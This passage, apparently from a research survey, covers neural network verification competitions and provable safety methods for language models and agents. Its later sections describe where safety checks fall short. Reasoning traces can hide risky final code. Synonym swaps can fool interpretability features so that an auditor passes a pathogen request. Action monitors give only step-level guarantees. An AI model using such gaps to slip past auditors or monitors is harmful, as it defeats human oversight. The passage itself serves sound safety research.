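A tool earns ten points for each correct answer and loses 150 for each wrong one. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100, and add up each tool's scores. Every benchmark therefore counts equally, however many problems it contains. Each of the 12 problems in cersyve, the benchmark of control certificates, is worth about eight points of the final score, while each of the 1,080 problems in safeNLP is worth about 0.1.

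The effect of a mistake on a verifier's score varies in the same way. In 2026 nnenum received one penalty on ACAS Xu, which lowered its score there from 98 to 90, and one on cersyve, which lowered its score there from 25 to 0. No benchmark score can fall below zero, so more mistakes on cersyve would not have lowered its score further. This limit helps explain how NeuralSAT came fourth with 94 penalties.

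Fast tools earned a bonus until the organisers dropped it in 2025. A proof that takes 99 seconds of a 100-second limit now counts as much as one that takes one second.

The competition has grown quickly. Kaulen and colleagues ranked seven tools on 16 regular benchmarks in 2025, and a year later there were 13 tools and 24 regular benchmarks. Running one tool on all the benchmarks takes up to 147.5 hours. Partly for this reason, the organisers have published their evaluation software so that teams can test tools on their own servers first.

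### The 2026 ranking

The next table gives the top six tools in the regular track, which had 3,373 problems. The highest possible score was 2,400.

| Tool | Score | Problems solved | Where its main method came from | What it also uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 3,164 | machine learning (linear bounds) | branch and bound, cutting planes, integer programming |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 3,108 | several communities at once | see below |
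| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 2,679 | programming languages (zonotopes) | branch and bound on inputs and ReLUs |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 2,637 | automated reasoning (clause learning) | bound propagation, linear programming |
| NNV | 1149.5 | 1,991 | control (star sets) | zonotopes, statistical methods |
| CORA | 1055.5 | 1,776 | control (reachable sets) | splitting on inputs and neurons |

α,β-CROWN also came first in 2025, followed by NeuralSAT, PyRAT and CORA. PyRAT ran on a machine without a graphics processor that year and on one with a graphics processor in 2026, which may have helped it to overtake NeuralSAT. In the extended track, α,β-CROWN had the best score on all six benchmarks, with Vibecheck second overall and PyRAT third.

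### Vibecheck

Vibecheck came second after only two months of development. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe of Stony Brook University built it with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. The name refers to "vibe coding", in which people tell an AI agent what they want and leave most or all of the programming to it. Bak described how they built the tool in a July 2026 blog post, *Verifying neural networks with vibe coding*.

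The tool combines methods from most of the communities in this field. It propagates bounds and adjusts the slopes for each ReLU as α,β-CROWN does, and it also uses zonotopes, star sets and mixed-integer programming. It splits problems into cases with a branch and bound solver for graphics processors, and its developers describe this solver as "maybe new".

The same laboratory also entered nnenum, an older verifier based on star sets. It came 11th and solved 1,378 problems, fewer than half as many as Vibecheck. Much of this gap arose because nnenum ran on about half of the benchmarks and did not use a graphics processor. On ACAS Xu the two solved almost the same number of problems, 183 and 186. Vibecheck matched α,β-CROWN on several benchmarks, including cersyve, but fell behind on harder ones, such as the networks from certified training.

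Researchers had spent about a decade developing the methods that Vibecheck uses, and had published most of them. The agent made them work together in one fast program. The competition probably made this easier, because its old benchmarks let any developer test each new version and see immediately where it fails.

Vibecheck does not show that a beginner could do the same. Bak helped develop nnenum, proposed three of the 2026 benchmarks and is one of the competition's two general chairs. The other chair, Taylor Johnson, helps develop NNV, and several other organisers also enter tools. This is a conflict of interest, but the organisers publish the result files and scoring scripts, so anyone can recalculate the ranking.

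### What the ranking leaves out

Competing teams also write many of the problems. At least 13 of the 24 regular benchmarks in 2026 came from people with a tool in the competition, and seven of those came from the α,β-CROWN team. For three of the seven, the team removed problems that its older method, CROWN, could already solve. This makes the benchmarks harder, but it judges difficulty by one method, so it also excludes problems that CROWN solves easily and zonotope methods do not.

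Proposers also simplify networks until the tools can handle them. One benchmark concerns learned indexes, which are networks that predict where a database has stored a record. The original design is a tree in which one network decides which network to run next. Verifiers could not handle that choice between networks, so the proposers trained a single larger network instead. The benchmark for YOLO, a well-known object detector, replaces the main part of the detector with a much smaller network. The vision transformers have only two or three layers. We can therefore learn little about the original systems from high scores on these benchmarks.

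Many of the problems are also fairly easy. SuperSimple, the basic verifier that never splits a problem into cases, solved 1,551 of the 3,373 problems. On the CORA team's benchmark of small image classifiers, it scored 96.7, close to the leaders. Konstantin Kaulen, who developed SuperSimple, entered it partly to identify benchmarks that no longer measure progress.

Another response is to make old problems harder on purpose. Relusplitter, from the group behind NeuralSAT, rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more undecided ReLUs. One way to do this uses the fact that a ReLU whose input z is always between 0 and 2 simply outputs z, and

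z = ReLU(z − 1) − ReLU(1 − z) + 1.

The verifier already knew the state of the old ReLU, but each of the new ones can be active or inactive.

A ranking also doesn't show how well tools complement one another. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, ran eight complete verifiers on 79 image classifiers, with default settings and an hour per problem. Three of the verifiers used graphics processors. Of these three, α,β-CROWN solved the most problems on digit classifiers, 2,247 out of 2,500. But on CIFAR-10 classifiers, BaDNB solved 2,332 problems and α,β-CROWN solved 1,828. BaDNB solved 250 CIFAR-10 problems that neither of the other two solved.

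Users can benefit from such differences by running two tools side by side. Among the verifiers that didn't use graphics processors, Neurify solved 915 CIFAR-10 problems and VeriNet solved 841 when given an hour per problem. Running both for half an hour per problem would have solved 963 with the same total computing time.

The credit each tool deserves is harder to measure. One measure is the number of problems that only that tool can solve. By this measure α,β-CROWN contributed nothing on the digit classifiers, because the two other tools that run on graphics processors together solved everything it did. König therefore also calculates the Shapley value, from game theory, which is the average number of new problems a tool adds when the tools join a team one at a time, taken over every possible order. Two identical tools then share the credit, whereas the first measure would give both zero.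 α,β-CROWN had the highest Shapley value on the digit classifiers.

When König applied the same analysis to the 2022 competition, α,β-CROWN dominated the other tools that used a graphics processor, although Marabou, which did not use one, solved some problems that α,β-CROWN could not. König attributes the difference mainly to the competition having only 17 networks for local robustness. Developers had also adapted their tools to the competition's benchmarks, while König used default settings. König chose the tools partly by their results in the 2021 and 2022 competitions, so the specific gaps may have closed since. But even in 2026 α,β-CROWN scored 56 points below the maximum, so another tool did better on at least one benchmark.

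### One field or several?

The leading verifiers are the best evidence that the communities have merged. NeuralSAT comes from automated reasoning but gets its bounds from a library that machine learning researchers wrote. PyRAT started from abstract interpretation and now splits on ReLUs. CORA, which also competes in ARCH-COMP, can train networks as well as verify them.

The researchers have also worked together. Shiqi Wang and Suman Jana, who had built ReluVal, co-wrote the 2021 paper that introduced the β in α,β-CROWN with Huan Zhang, who had developed CROWN, and Zico Kolter, who had trained networks on dual bounds. Developers of Marabou, PyRAT, NNV, CAISAR and Vehicle contributed to the 2025 paper by Cordeiro and colleagues.

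Some groups publish in several communities. The references that Ladner and colleagues give for NeuralSAT include papers at CAV, at a software engineering conference and at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Those for CORA include papers at a control conference and at ICLR. These few groups were all already in the competition, so their publications are weak evidence of how much attention other researchers give to verification.

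In the abstract of a talk, *Formal Methods for Machine Learning*, Caterina Urban, who works on abstract interpretation, writes that much of the research in this area has proceeded with "minimal dialogue and collaboration" with the machine learning community, which often fails to appreciate it. Cordeiro and colleagues likewise draw training and verification as two parallel pipelines. Verification tools have a formal language for properties, but people who train networks to satisfy a property usually state it informally.

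None of the competition's 13 tools uses randomised smoothing, whose certificates apply to a smoothed version of the network and so do not fit the competition's rules. As a result, researchers who work on smoothing and those who build the competing tools have no common ranking, although both groups work on provable robustness.

Sharing a file format has not solved every practical problem either. König found that many verifiers failed on networks they should have been able to read, even though all the networks were in ONNX format. Neurify, for instance, failed on many digit classifiers because it expects images as arrays with two or four dimensions, and the images for these classifiers had three.

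The people who build verifiers now seem to form one field, with common problems, overlapping methods and an annual meeting. Most of machine learning is outside that field, with the main exception of certified training, which relies on the methods used in verifiers.

### Aviation and engineering software

Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft equipment, proposed a benchmark to bring verification researchers and the aerospace industry closer. The benchmark has three networks that use recent sensor readings to estimate how much longer an aircraft component will last. Airlines could use such estimates to replace parts when they wear out instead of on a fixed schedule, and pilots could see the estimates during a flight.

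The benchmark has three kinds of property. Robustness properties require the estimate to stay stable when between 2 and 16 readings change by 5% to 40%. Monotonicity properties require it to move in the right direction when readings shift. The rest require it to stay within a certain range when the readings lie in certain ranges. In 2026 seven tools solved all 62 problems, with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples, so verifiers can already handle an industrial network of this size (up to about 262,000 parameters). A second Collins Aerospace benchmark, in the extended track, has 1.8 million parameters and 1.2 million inputs.

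Aircraft makers need regulators' approval to use a network for anything critical to safety, and must show, among other things, that it has no unintended functions. In 2023 Collins Aerospace and EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, published a joint report on using formal methods for this purpose. The report shows that a regulator is interested in such proofs, but not that it would accept one as grounds for approval. Collins Aerospace presents its networks as an example for future aircraft.

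Engineers can also verify neural networks in software they already use. MathWorks offers a MATLAB library for this, and NNV and CORA also run in MATLAB. Most machine learning researchers work in Python, however, so the NNV team has rewritten its tool in Python as n2v, which needs no paid licence. n2v first entered the competition in 2026 and came eighth.

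## Language models and proposals for provably safe AI

Some language models have more than a trillion parameters, while the vision transformers in the 2026 competition have about 70,000. But the competition also includes VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, so whether a verifier can handle a network does not depend only on the network's size.

### Why parameter counts mislead

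In the running example, if x1 is within 0.1 of 0.8 and x2 is within 0.1 of 0, both ReLUs are always active, so the verifier has no cases to split. Over the full range of inputs, both ReLUs are undecided, so the same network is much harder to verify.

The same is true of VGG-16. Ladner and colleagues report that its 18 properties allow changes ranging from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. Changing one pixel affects only the first-layer units whose window contains it, so most ReLUs in that layer keep their state. A proof about one pixel is therefore weak evidence that verifiers can handle changes to the whole image.

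The number of inputs matters too. Another benchmark has networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, so a verifier can cut the input region into small squares. The vision transformers are about a thousand times smaller, but each of their 3,072 input values can change by 1/255.

Memory use also depends on more than the weights. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested a network with one very wide hidden layer and about 4 GB of weights. Computing bounds for 2,048 input regions at once took about 27 GB of memory.

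### Attention

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for every possible next token. It represents each token as a list of numbers. Its attention layers determine how much the other tokens affect each token's list. They score a pair of tokens by multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products, then turn the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

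Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, name the products in attention as a reason transformers are hard to verify. A ReLU network multiplies its values only by fixed weights, but in attention both factors depend on the input. If a lies in [−1, 1], then a·a lies in [0, 1], but interval arithmetic gives [−1, 1] because it treats the two factors as unrelated.

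*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes sets with polynomials, which can represent such products exactly. It also uses the fact that attention weights add up to 1. Suppose three weights lie in [0.5, 0.7], [0.3, 0.5] and [0.2, 0.4]. The first two ranges both include 0.5, so the ranges alone do not prove that the first weight is the largest. But the lower limits add up to 1, so the weights must be exactly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

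Zhang and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Earlier researchers had found two attention heads in its first layer that seemed to detect repeated names. An attention head is a part of a layer that computes its own set of weights. Zhang and colleagues let every number in the token representations change by up to 0.0005. They proved that the token with the most weight stays the same on all 60 test sentences for one head, but on only one sentence for the other. The two heads are therefore less alike than they appear on unchanged text.

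They also tested, on 50 texts of eight tokens each, whether the whole model's most probable next token stays the same when each number changes by up to 0.002. The method certified 45 texts against the 20 most likely tokens, but only 20 texts against the full vocabulary of about 50,000.

These whole-model certificates are not strict proofs, because one step replaces the network with a linear approximation whose error Zhang and colleagues estimate from samples. They double the estimate for safety, and found no counterexamples in 450 checks on GPT-2 and a smaller model. They also give a looser formula that would avoid the sampling.

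The certified regions are also too small to contain any other text. They cover changes of 0.001 to 0.002, only 3–7% of the change needed to reach the nearest other token, so the certificate does not cover a synonym or a typing error.

### Checking an interpretation

Some researchers try to understand language models by training a simpler network to stand in for part of the model. Each unit of the simpler network, called a feature, should represent something a person can name. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) gives an example in which replacing a word with a synonym changed the features for a request about growing a pathogen to "workplace culture". A safety auditor who read only the features would have let the request through.

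They used a verifier to bound the difference between the stand-in and the part of GPT-2 it represents. For one early layer, the difference in every coordinate was typically below 1, about as large as the changes that paraphrases cause in the model itself. The bounds were larger for later layers. Attacks also found larger differences there, so loose bounds are not the only cause.

Training a stand-in on whole sets of inputs reduced its bound by about 90%, but only two or three of its 20 most active features could be proved to stay among the top 20. This may be partly due to GPT-2 itself, since replacing one word with a synonym changed its predicted next token in 21% of cases.

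These proofs treat each layer separately, because verifiers do not yet scale to following a set of sentences through the whole model. Ladner and Althoff ran paraphrases through GPT-2, recorded the values that reached each layer and enclosed them in a region. The proof covers that region, but a paraphrase they did not run could produce values outside it.

### Compact proofs

Understanding how a network works can also make it easier to verify. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied small transformers that receive K numbers and output the largest. They proved lower bounds on the models' accuracy over all possible inputs.

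Running such a model on every input would prove its exact accuracy, but this quickly becomes impractical. With 64 possible numbers and K = 4, there are almost 17 million inputs, and each number added to the input multiplies this by 64. A shorter proof must show why the network is right on many inputs at once, for instance because its attention gives more weight to larger numbers.

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on models from 151 training runs. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and a more faithful account of how it works gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was small, patternless deviations from the mechanism. A short proof has to use the worst case for each one, and these worst-case errors add up. This would probably be a much bigger problem in a language model, whose mechanisms are far less tidy.

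### Bounding the replies to one prompt

A language model usually picks each token at random according to the probabilities it assigns, so the same prompt can lead to many replies. Researchers can fix the prompt and ask how likely a bad reply is, instead of asking how one output changes over many inputs.

Suppose a model replies "no" with probability 0.7 and "yes" with probability 0.2, and nobody has examined its other replies. If "yes" is harmful and "no" is not, the probability of a harmful reply is between 0.2 and 0.3. Examining more replies narrows the range.

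*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a form of branch and bound. The program keeps a tree of partial replies and always extends the most probable one. A separate check, such as a classifier for toxic language, labels each finished reply. The bounds are valid whenever the search stops. Because the program needs only the model's next-token probabilities and never has to bound anything inside the network, it works on models with up to 70 billion parameters.

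Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt "risky" if the probability of a bad reply is provably above 10%, and "safe" if it is provably at most 10%. They tested 300 prompts designed to provoke toxic replies. Llama-3.3-70B was risky on 279 and safe on one. Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, was risky on 54 and safe on 142. The search left the rest undecided. A "safe" prompt can still draw a toxic reply up to one time in ten, a rate that would be unacceptable for most uses.

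Reply length is the main limit, because the number of possible replies grows exponentially with it. Wadhwa and colleagues capped replies at 16 or 32 tokens, while ordinary answers often run to hundreds.

Some harmful replies are too rare for this search to find quickly. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) steer the search towards them, using a direction in the model's activations that tends to go with harmful text. Unreliable steering doesn't make the result wrong, because each harmful reply found adds its true probability to the lower bound on the probability of harm. In one of their examples, ordinary sampling found no harmful replies, so its lower bound was zero. A lower bound can only show that a model is unsafe, because the true probability of harm may be higher.

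A proof about one prompt does not cover others, so Wadhwa and colleagues drew prompts at random from a large collection and computed a confidence interval for the share that are risky. In their privacy test, a prompt is risky if the model reveals a leaked email address more than 10% of the time. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts in this test are risky for each of five models. This statistical certificate is built from deterministic ones, and it depends on how they assembled the collection.

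They also examined two models that write out their reasoning before answering. When the code drafted in the reasoning passed a security check, the final answer was still risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other, so someone who read only the reasoning would miss the risk.

| Work | Model | What the guarantee covers | Kind of guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross and colleagues | small transformers | accuracy over all inputs | deterministic |
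| Zhang and colleagues, first-layer attention | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | a tiny region around one text | deterministic |
| Zhang and colleagues, next token | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | a tiny region around one text | depends on a sampled error estimate |
| Ladner and Althoff | single layers of GPT-2 | a region around recorded values | deterministic |
| Wadhwa and colleagues, one prompt | 4 to 70 billion parameters | short replies to that prompt | deterministic |
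| Wadhwa and colleagues, many prompts | 4 to 70 billion parameters | a collection of prompts | statistical |

None of these results shows that a large language model behaves acceptably on every prompt.

### Checking actions and outputs

Another option is to leave the model unverified and check what it produces. Shields do this for robots, and a similar program can inspect each action of a language model agent before it takes effect. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, finds that such monitoring is the only approach with demonstrated use in production. The monitor's guarantees cover one or a few steps at a time. In one study, blocking most individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead agents to complete the task safely.

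The monitor also needs rules, which language models can translate from English into a formal language. The survey finds that these translations are often grammatically correct but wrong in meaning. A proof based on such a translation gives false assurance.

For some outputs, nobody has stated what would count as correct. In *SoK*, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) reviewed formal methods for fact-checking. Automated systems routinely match new claims against ones people have already checked, but there is no agreed criterion for when two claims are the same. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) avoids this problem by limiting its proofs to stated calculations, such as how much of an argument the evidence covers according to a given formula. It does not attempt the formal description of the world needed to prove that a legal brief is sound or a diagnosis correct.

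### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes building AI systems around such a description. In this approach, a system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on three components:

- a world model, which describes how the system affects its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

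The cart from the section on robotics has all three. Its world model is x' = x + u, its specification is that x stays in [−1, 1], and the barrier function argument is the proof. Some versions of the approach require only a proved upper limit on the probability of a violation, rather than a proof that none can occur. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set up a programme called Safeguarded AI to develop the approach.

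Critics doubt that anyone can write an adequate world model for an AI system that acts among people. A misleading message, for example, does harm through what its readers believe and do, and nobody has reliable equations for those responses. Critics also doubt that anyone can specify harm. Wadhwa and colleagues accept that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, so their guarantees refer to a particular checking program.

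The proposal's answer to the first objection is that a world model only has to include the effects that matter for the specification, and can allow for more possibilities than really exist. For example, proving that an insulin pump with an AI controller never delivers more than a set dose per hour requires a model of the pump but not of the patient, while proving that it never harms the patient requires a model of the patient's body, meals and exercise.

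This answer is convincing for narrow machines with clear limits but much weaker for a general assistant. If the world model allows for any human reaction, almost every message counts as potentially dangerous. Ruling out some reactions requires knowledge about people that a verifier cannot supply.

### Replacing networks with verified programs

In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark proposes using the most powerful networks to discover algorithms and write them out as ordinary programs with proofs, rather than deploying the networks themselves. A person writes the specification, and an AI system writes the program and the proof. A small checker, which Tegmark puts at about 300 lines of Python, confirms the proof, so nobody has to trust the AI system or read its code. Tegmark has also argued for provably safe systems with the computer scientist Steve Omohundro.

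Language models are already used with conventional verifiers. *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (2026) describes models that propose loop invariants, statements that remain true each time a loop repeats. A sound verifier rejects any invalid proposal, so an incorrect one wastes time but cannot produce a false proof.

Tegmark reports that AI systems given only a specification produced a verified program in 27% of cases in Lean, 44% in Rust and 82% in Dafny. Dafny, a language designed for verification, finds many proofs automatically, which probably explains part of the difference. On the easier task of proving that an existing program meets its specification, success rose from 68% to 96% in a year. These figures date from 2025, and current models would probably do better.

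It is harder to say how much of a network's ability can be turned into a program with a useful specification. Tegmark conjectures that this share grows as AI systems become more intelligent, because they get better at analysing what they know. He gives the example of an algorithm for flying a rocket to a space station, where success is fairly easy to define. An AI system might turn a pedestrian detector into readable code, but there would be no definition of a pedestrian to check the code against.

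### What cheaper proofs change

AI agents can now write very large machine-checked proofs, so the work of proving things is less of an obstacle than it was when researchers made these proposals. This should help wherever somebody already knows what to prove. For instance, agents could prove that the code of a verifier such as Vibecheck is sound, or construct the long arguments that connect a property of a network to the behaviour of a whole vehicle.

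Agents might also find the explanations that compact proofs require. But some true properties of ReLU networks probably have no short proof for even a skilled agent to find. Programs written with verification in mind are more promising, because their author can choose a structure that makes the proof easy.

Making proofs easier to produce does not ensure that a specification matches what its writer intended. Suppose someone wants a program that sorts a list but specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and an agent can prove that it does. The writer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Sorting has a well-known correct specification, so an expert would notice the omission. A missing condition in a rule about persuasion or medical advice would be harder to spot.

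Agents can help people test a specification, for example by looking for unwanted programs that satisfy it or by trying to prove that it rules out past accidents. This would probably catch many mistakes, but someone still has to recognise which programs are unwanted. World models have a similar limit. An agent can prove how the cart behaves for any given motor strength, but finding that strength requires a measurement.
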